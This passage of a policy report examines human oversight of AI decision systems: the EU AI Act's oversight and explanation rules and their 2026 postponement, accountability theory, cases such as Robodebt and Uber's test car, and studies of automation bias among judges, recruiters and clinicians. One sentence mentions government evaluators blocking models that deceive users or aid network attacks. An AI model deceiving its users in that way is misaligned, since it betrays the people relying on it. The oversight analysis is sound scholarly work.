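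Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. An applicant could therefore use it even if the credit officer had read the file carefully. The tenant would already receive the judge's written reasons, but these might not mention that a tool had summarised the papers. An explanation of the tool's role would give the tenant a reason to compare the dates.

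The right does not cover AI for critical infrastructure, is subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc expects it to remain less prominent than the GDPR's equivalent. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC takes the more ambitious view that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 only partly supports that purpose, because it entitles the tenant to an explanation but not a new decision, and the deployer that explains the company's software may not understand it very well.

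### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before the rules for Annex III would have started to apply. The official reasons were that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. A separate proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR is still under negotiation.

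| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy, Article 4 | Already applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight, Articles 14 and 26, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

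If the first unit of a system reaches the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules don't apply to that system until its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model share the exemption. The court service could use its existing tool until August 2030 before the oversight duties took effect, while the exemption for a private bank's unchanged scoring system has no end date. Frequent updates may end many of these exemptions earlier, depending on which changes count as significant.

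The amending regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not postpone Article 86, so it is unclear when that article takes effect. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk for Article 86 until December 2027, or that the exemption for older systems covers this right too. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators postponed other parts by name and could have included Article 86. The applicant's argument on timing is plausible, but the exemption for older systems is a serious obstacle because it concerns the whole Act.

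The literacy duty applies now, but under the amended text, providers and deployers need only support the development of their staff's knowledge. The text expressly does not require them to guarantee any individual's level. A court service can therefore comply even if one of its judges doesn't understand the tool's limits.

There is also no final official guidance on how to comply with Articles 14 and 26, though the amending regulation requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on both. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final classification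 guidelines by the end of 2026.

Harmonised standards would help providers more, because a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

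A standard on human oversight exists only as a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's listing for the draft, gives a publication date of 7 August and a public enquiry period ending on 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard's requirements and guidance as covering all sectors and intended primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. Even the finished standard may therefore offer more guidance to the company than to the court service. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how these standards are made.

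In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the postponement but, unlike critics who wanted the duties sooner, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The extra time will help human oversight only if the guidance explains what the Act leaves open, such as how much time an overseer needs and what evidence shows that oversight works.

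### Other laws, other overseers

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, places its duties on states. Under Article 8, they must ensure that adequate transparency and oversight requirements are in place, suited to the context and the risks. Article 9 requires measures for accountability and responsibility. Neither article describes an individual overseer or a stop button. A state could implement them partly through a law like the AI Act, or it could rely more on inspections by public bodies.

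The Convention is more specific about challenging a decision. States must ensure that people significantly affected by an AI system can get enough information to contest decisions it made or substantially informed, and can complain to a competent authority. This helps make someone accountable even if nobody oversaw the system while it ran. For private companies not acting for the state, however, governments may either apply the Convention's obligations or address the risks by other measures.

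Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Colorado's legislators have since reopened the law, and in 2025 they moved its starting date from February to June 2026, so the original text may be out of date.

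The original Colorado approach, human review on appeal, saves the cost of having a person check every file and focuses reviewers on people who think something went wrong. But it misses people who never appeal, so it might correct one refusal and leave the others in place. Under Article 14, a capable overseer might notice that a score is unfair to one group of applicants before any of them complains.

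The three main AI proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law, would make the government the overseer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

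These evaluators would examine models, not individual decisions. If they found that a model deceives its users or helps people attack computer networks, the government could keep it off the market. But a model that passed could still get the tenant's date wrong.

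## How the four ideas depend on one another, and what happens when one is missing

Government evaluators and the judge would each deal with only part of the problem. Some division of this kind is unavoidable, and it works only if the parts connect. Four claims describe how they are supposed to:

1. Holding a person to account is fair only if that person had the authority to decide and enough control to act.
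2. Control is blind without the information that oversight supplies.
3. Oversight changes nothing unless the overseer may intervene or can report to a forum.
4. Authority is legitimate only if someone can call its holder to account.

All four are plausible, but none of them holds without exceptions.

### Answering for what one could not control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies the link between responsibility and control to machines that learn. On this account, people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do in normal use. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

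A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records which kinds of terrain were easy to cross and uses this record to choose its route. The vehicle then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars. Nobody had enough control to bear responsibility, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. Society must either face this gap or give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic.

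Liability law requires less control. Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. This would refute the first claim if holding people to account meant only making them pay. But those who pay under strict liability have usually chosen the risky activity, profit from it, and can insure against it or stop, so they controlled whether to take the risk even though they didn't control the accident.

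English judges have stretched the link further. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not tell whose fibres had caused the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. An employer might therefore pay 30% of the damages for a cancer it had not caused, though it had controlled the dust in its own workplace. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim can claim the full damages from any one of the employers.

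Authority has a different exception, for people who act without it. The Australian officials in *Davis* screened out requests that only the minister could decide. It would be absurd to excuse them from explaining this because they lacked authority, when that lack is what they had to explain. A more defensible version of the first claim is that nobody should be blamed for failing to use a power they did not have, though a duty to explain can apply more widely than blame.

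### Information and the power to use it

The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had plenty of control on the morning of 28 March 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was escaping. But *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts that the instruments showed the valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted, according to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019).

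Some forms of control need much less information. Since the "flash crash" of 2010, financial markets have had tripwires that halt trading when algorithms behave unusually, and nobody has to understand the cause first. But somebody had to study the market to choose the triggers, and halting has to be safe, whereas at Three Mile Island it was dangerous to switch something off.

The reverse problem is having information without the power to act. *Humanwashing* traces some of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". A colleague who keeps someone in the loop passes on news and doesn't normally expect them to do anything. In an engineer's control loop, a controller takes readings from sensors and sends instructions to a motor. A legal requirement for a "human in the loop" seems to call for someone who can control the system, but an organisation can satisfy it by only keeping someone informed.

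People often behave better when an overseer is watching, even one with no power to intervene. The effect lasts only as long as they think somebody might act on what the overseer sees. Journalists, for example, have no authority over a ministry, but their readers include voters, members of parliament and lawyers, who can act on what they report.

Juries are the best exception to the claim about legitimate authority. An English jury can convict a person of murder without giving reasons, and nobody may punish the jurors for their verdict. Most people accept this power because the jurors sit for one trial, a judge controls the evidence they hear, and a higher court can quash the conviction. An official who decides thousands of cases over many years faces few of these limits, so the duty to explain matters much more. A department that uses an automated system is closer to that official than to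 a jury.

The same person does not have to have accountability, authority, oversight and control. A separate overseer may be better, since people are poor judges of their own work, as long as the overseer's findings reach someone with control.

### Taking away one element at a time

The table gives a real case for each of four incomplete combinations of the four ideas. No case fits its label perfectly, because real failures usually have several causes.

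| Present | Missing | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Authority | Notre-Dame Cathedral, Paris, 2019 | An employee received a fire alert but did not call the fire brigade |
| Accountability | Control | Uber's self-driving test car, Arizona, 2018 | The safety driver faced criminal liability and the company did not |
| Control | Accountability | Facial recognition in Detroit | Police leaders and suppliers blamed the investigators |
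| Authority | Oversight | Michigan's benefit fraud system | The state took money from people it had wrongly accused |

According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, the alert at Notre-Dame contained only the word "fire" and no precise location. The employee on duty was alone and on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager, who did not pick up. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The paper lists insufficient power and a lack of courage among the causes, so the employee may have had more authority than he realised.

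An office overseer without authority becomes a rubber stamp. If a clerk must sign every refusal, the signature is not evidence that the clerk agreed with it.

Michigan's unemployment agency had ample legal power. Its software, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they didn't answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any official looking at the case. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found an error rate of 93%. Among the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were still wrong. Human review helped, but with almost half of the reviewed accusations still wrong, assigning a reviewer to each case would not be enough to fix the agency's problem.

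### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall. One of the pilots then raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through his controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly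 lowered the nose, the warning came back.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish's most telling point is that, for certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so on paper only the pilots could have failed. US regulations reinforce this by making the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. The rule gives the pilot both authority and responsibility, but doesn't account for how much of the flying the computers do.

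In Uber's case, a test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the safety driver with only 0.2 seconds left, roughly a human reaction time. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The driver was partly responsible, since she was looking down and had allegedly been watching her phone. But Uber had given her a job in which she waited at the controls for long periods with nothing to do.

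Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, and victims sued the manufacturer. Elish sees two relevant differences: the technicians had no way to know that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Moral crumple zones seem to form most easily right after a dramatic accident in which someone was visibly at the controls.

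Elish studied public perceptions in the United States, not legal liability, and a careful court could judge more fairly than the press. But official investigators can make the same mistake. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit another ship and ten sailors died. Its captain distrusted an error-prone new navigation system and had put it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. Steering then passed to a different station, and the on-screen notice was too small for the helmsmen to spot. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

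### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure. It used fixed rules and arithmetic, not modern AI, to recover welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error from the financial year 2010–11 onward. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in August 2022, found that the scheme did not produce accurate results.

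The fault lay in "income averaging". Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's income for a longer period and spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in a year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She claimed benefits only in the other 13 fortnights, when she earned nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. She owes nothing, but she receives a debt notice and has to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

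By the end of 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. It continued to raise debts from averaging alone until November 2019.

The Robodebt scheme continued despite oversight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging while the scheme was running. When a tribunal cancels one person's debt, that does not by itself change the method used to calculate everyone else's. The Royal Commission's final report also criticised the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman, two of the bodies that might have forced a change.

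The government had control throughout because it could have changed the rules at any time. It had authority to recover real overpayments but not to create debts in this way, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the inquiry's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". For years, accountability fell on the wrong people. Recipients had to explain themselves to the department, while the officials and ministers behind the scheme had to explain themselves fully only once a commissioner could summon witnesses and demand documents. In a sealed chapter, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, referred some of those involved for civil or criminal proceedings.

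Robodebt therefore supports the third claim but also shows its limit. The overseers did report to forums, but a report achieves little if the forum can't or won't impose consequences.

The inquiry called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But a reviewer told only to check the averaging on each notice could not have helped the student, because the sums were correct. The reviewer would have needed permission to reject the method, or at least to ask for evidence of fortnightly earnings. The inquiry's recommendations went beyond individual reviewers and included a body to monitor and audit automated decisions across government.

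### Rules that give false comfort

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. He concluded that most evidence suggests people cannot oversee algorithms as these policies expect. He also concluded that rules on human oversight make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who use it, which would matter even if people could do what the policies expect.

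Green's example of false comfort is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it held that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

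His example of shifted blame is Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The investigators did make mistakes, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

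Green's remedy is institutional oversight, which comes before anyone uses the system. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, the division of work between people and the algorithm would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion, while people alone should make a decision that needs a lot of it if the algorithm is poor. If the agency wanted to combine the two, it would need evidence from experiments, ideally with the staff who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

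This holds those who have control accountable and requires evidence before harm occurs. Robodebt is an awkward case for the second stage because an elected government had adopted it as policy. The written justification might have been more useful if it had forced officials to test averaging on real earnings. Approval in advance also leaves someone else to correct individual errors, such as the tenant's date.

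Others who doubt human oversight draw nearly the opposite lesson. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is puzzled that lawmakers want to insert people into systems despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. In an earlier manuscript, which Crootof and colleagues quote, she argued that the law should sometimes prohibit people from entering the loop because they would add error and bias. Green would accept something close to this when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. Lobel and Green disagree mainly about how many public decisions meet those conditions.

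### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers should decide what the person is for before asking which tasks people or machines do better. Engineers have drawn up lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" since 1951. Assigning tasks from such lists may not produce the best of both, because a person and a machine together form a new system with new ways to fail, as at Three Mile Island. The table lists the nine roles they identify for the person, and adds what a person would need to fill each.

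| Role | Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and fit the result to the case | Information, and power to change the output |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Working controls and enough time |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Knowledge of how it came about |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Time to listen to them |
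| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | A fair share of control |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something, or stand for human values | Sometimes little more than presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Power to delay it |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A job |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Knowledge of both |

One person can fill several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. A judge who takes time to hear the tenant out protects the tenant's dignity but may correct fewer drafts that morning. If legislators include a person only to bear liability, and give that person no control, they deliberately create a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate the whole system, including its screens, training and staffing, instead of just placing a human in it.

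Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) examines the overseer's position in an organisation. The law may require a human as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply-chain input. Each form creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation that controls the automation, which affects who is accountable. The judge fits the description of a final decision-maker, and Uber's safety driver fits that of a system operator. A supply-chain input might be a contractor's employee who checks outputs in bulk for a client they never meet.

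Goldenfein accepts that oversight often fails to improve performance, and argues that it survives partly because managers can use it to balance efficiency, legal compliance and the distribution of liability. This would explain why organisations keep paying for overseers who catch so few errors, which Green's critique leaves unexplained.

*Humanwashing* proposes a simpler test for any claim that a system has a human in the loop, which is to ask what effect the person has on the system's decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. The paper names the practice after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The test works well for the corrective role, but it is less fair to a person whose job is to explain a decision or listen to an applicant, because they may do that job properly without changing any results.

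*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that giving a human more influence over a decision can make it harder to work out what they should answer for. A driver who can only accept or ignore a suggested route has little influence, but it is easy to say afterwards what the driver contributed. The driver has much more influence if they and the software plan the trip together through a long exchange of questions and answers. But even a complete log of that exchange may not show who caused a mistake, because the driver's answers change what the software asks next, and its questions change the driver's thinking.

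### Owing an explanation without being at fault

Baum and colleagues, who want users of AI agents to set instructions beforehand and inspect the results, offer a reply to Matthias that doesn't depend on tracing the cause. They separate answerability, the duty to explain, from blame. In their example, a researcher whose agent turned away students must answer to those students whether or not she did anything wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability.

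She might justify what happened by arguing that the agent rightly gave priority to more urgent commitments. She might offer an excuse, conceding that the refusals were wrong but showing that she could not reasonably have foreseen them. She could also say that her role did not require her to prevent the harm. If none of these answers is available, she can apologise, and blame may be appropriate.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for conduct they had an opportunity to avoid. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener, who points to an earlier opportunity. The researcher could take precautions against this type of harm when she wrote the agent's instructions, even if she could not foresee the particular refusal. Matthias's operator could likewise owe an account of the precautions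 taken before the vehicle set off across Mars.

If the researcher's instructions were adequate and the agent did not follow them, the provider that built the agent also owes an explanation. The researcher and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a pie, in which a larger slice for one party leaves less for the others. The practical problem is then whom to ask first.

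This closes only part of the gap, because a student would know who owes an explanation but not who must pay compensation. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting the burden of liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, because contracts and distance often shield the organisations that create AI products.

Strict answerability could also produce new moral crumple zones. It depends on people hearing an explanation before they assign blame, and Elish's cases suggest that the public often assigns blame first. The best protection is to apply the theory's own condition and ask what precautions each party had a real opportunity to take. Uber's safety driver could have watched the road, and she had to answer for failing to do so. But Uber had to explain why the automatic brakes were disabled and why the software could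 not recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing, because she had no way to fix either problem.

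## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors?

Human overseers must notice that a machine is wrong before they can prevent harm, whether they have 0.2 seconds to react to a warning, as Uber's safety driver did, or as long as the day's caseload allows, as a judge reading a summary does. Researchers have tested how often people notice, usually by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how much of it they accept. The results vary widely between tasks, and they also show that reviewers can add errors by overturning correct answers.

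### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system gives 200 yes-or-no answers, of which 10 (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors leaves 6 in place. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the 190 right answers, that adds 3.8 errors on average. Review then reduces the average total only from 10 to 9.8.

Let *e* be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

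*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the machine gets 5% of answers wrong and the reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the correct ones, the reviewer must catch more than 38% of the machine's errors to reduce the total number of errors. The table shows the effect of a better reviewer, and then of a better machine.

| Wrong answers out of 200 | Share caught | Errors missed | Right answers overturned | Errors after review |
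|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 6 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 80% | 2 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | about 4 | about 4.4 |

In the last row, a good reviewer more than doubles the number of errors. Even a reviewer who caught both of the machine's mistakes would introduce about four new ones. As a system improves, its overseers therefore have to be more careful about when they override it.

The condition gives all errors equal weight, though some are often more harmful than others. In the last row, the reviewer removes 1.6 errors and adds about 4, so review is still worthwhile if each error removed is at least two and a half times as harmful as each error added. This could easily be true if the reviewer looked only at refusals of a benefit, where the machine's errors leave people without money and the reviewer's errors cost the state a payment.

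Manheim and Homewood's product of coverage, detection and remediation leaves out the errors that reviewers add. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes them in synergy, the most demanding of its three standards for effective oversight. Synergy requires people to reject bad outputs and trust good ones, so that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. The less demanding standards are error detection and, below it, handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails.

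### Language models in legal work

Research on language models in law has mostly tested the models, not the people who check their output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of this research, found studies of hallucinations in general-purpose models, errors in commercial research tools, preferences between AI and human answers in legal education, and AI models' ability to verify citations. None of these topics covers how often lawyers or judges notice a model's mistakes.

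In the citation study, researchers planted errors in legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The system that found the most errors caught 83%, but it flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. With 10 wrong citations among 200, it would flag about 8 of them and at least 9 correct ones. A lawyer who deleted everything it flagged would therefore remove more correct citations than wrong ones. Looking up each flagged citation would save the correct ones, but about two wrong ones would still reach the court.

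A well-written text can also mislead experts, at least for a while. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The judgments they wrote cited nonexistent statutes and applied real provisions to irrelevant points. At first glance, even the exam jury thought they looked legally valid. The jury was looking for faults, and a judge with a heavy caseload may be less inclined to do so.

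Some people may learn to check AI output by encountering its errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among students who had never seen one. But the ratings are self-reported, and the causation could run the other way, since people who check more will find more fabrications.

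### Recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on people who make selection decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 volunteers add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each volunteer would do. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between these volunteers, presented as applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if they chose well.

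One group of professionals had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow the AI's advice very often, and they followed the fair and the generic AI equally often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

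This weak influence still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women, but with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. The overseers rejected useful advice and also let some of the discrimination through. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

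In a University of Washington experiment, participants followed biased advice more closely. They chose three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices reflected the bias of the advice. The two experiments differ in how much people deferred to the machine, but in both, biased advice led to biased choices.

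### Judges with risk scores

The best evidence from a working court comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, helps determine a recommendation to the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

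Nobody can observe how a person who had to pay cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so it is impossible to simply count the judge's mistakes. But because cases were assigned by chance, the two groups were alike apart from the recommendation, and the researchers could estimate the difference in their error rates.

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not, a difference of about one decision in eighteen. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy about who would miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The judge also did not become clearly better at choosing which recommendations to reject. These results are interim. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, tentatively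 suggested that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

The judge was often right to disagree with the recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's own decisions. Following all of them would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The judge therefore protected some people from a bad recommendation, but would have made the same decision in those cases without seeing it.

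Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this trial together with other research on risk scores, most of it American. They found that the scores had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, with no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, the tool's influence on judges declined over time. When judges there departed from its advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, so the freedom to override the tool also allowed bias into sentencing.

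Their review also covers a 2019 experiment by Ben Green (the critic of oversight policies) and Yiling Chen, in which members of the public predicted defendants' behaviour. People who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted better than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. This fails the standard of synergy, because human involvement made the predictions less accurate than the algorithm's own. Judges have information that the participants lacked, so the same need not happen in court.

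### Doctors with wrong advice

Automation bias appears most clearly in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

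At these rates, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of those 40 images right. They would have scored 70% by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced readers got about 71% right, barely better than accepting every suggestion. However, an AI that was wrong 30% of the time would be a poor product, and the deliberate build-up of trust probably made the readers less careful.

Eye-tracking in another mammography experiment offers a possible explanation. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked less at cancers that the AI had missed. The share of cancers that the median reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Similarly, a judge who trusts a summary may not open the letter that contradicts it.

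Bauer cites a study of knee scans as an example of a failure that Article 14's clause on automation bias "anticipates and cannot prevent". Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, with a two-week break in between. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias, because in those cases the clinician answered correctly without the AI but incorrectly after seeing its wrong diagnosis.

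That figure is a share of the errors the clinicians made with the AI. In 8,000 readings, they made about 1,020 errors without the AI and 290 with it. The AI misled them 132 times and corrected them 833 times.

The results also include the figures needed to apply the condition for useful review. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings. Clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in roughly two-thirds of these, and they went wrong in fewer than 1% of the readings where the AI was right. The combined error rate was 3.6%, compared with 9.1% for the AI alone and 12.8% for the clinicians alone. The combination showed synergy, meaning it did better than either alone, which counts against Bauer's use of the study as evidence that oversight fails.

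It does support the narrower worry that people do not notice when they are being misled. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. An organisation therefore cannot find out how well its overseers perform by asking them.

### What improves performance

There is much less evidence about remedies than about failures. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that the reviews generally recommended remedies without assessing whether they worked. Individual experiments have tested some of these remedies.

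Langer and colleagues include time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. *Check the box!*, an experiment on screening job applicants with AI, found that how thoroughly people verified the information affected the quality of their decisions. But people may not use the time they have. In the knee study, the average reading took 14.0 seconds without AI and 9.4 with it, although nobody was rushing the clinicians. It is therefore unclear whether judges would check more if a court gave them fewer files.

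**Training with planted errors** could plausibly help because the trainer knows the right answer and can tell overseers at once what they missed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never received such feedback. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Warnings have also had limited success. The knee clinicians saw examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand and a confidence level beside each diagnosis, but still followed some wrong answers that the system had marked as doubtful. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays also followed wrong advice after being told that the system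 was unreliable.

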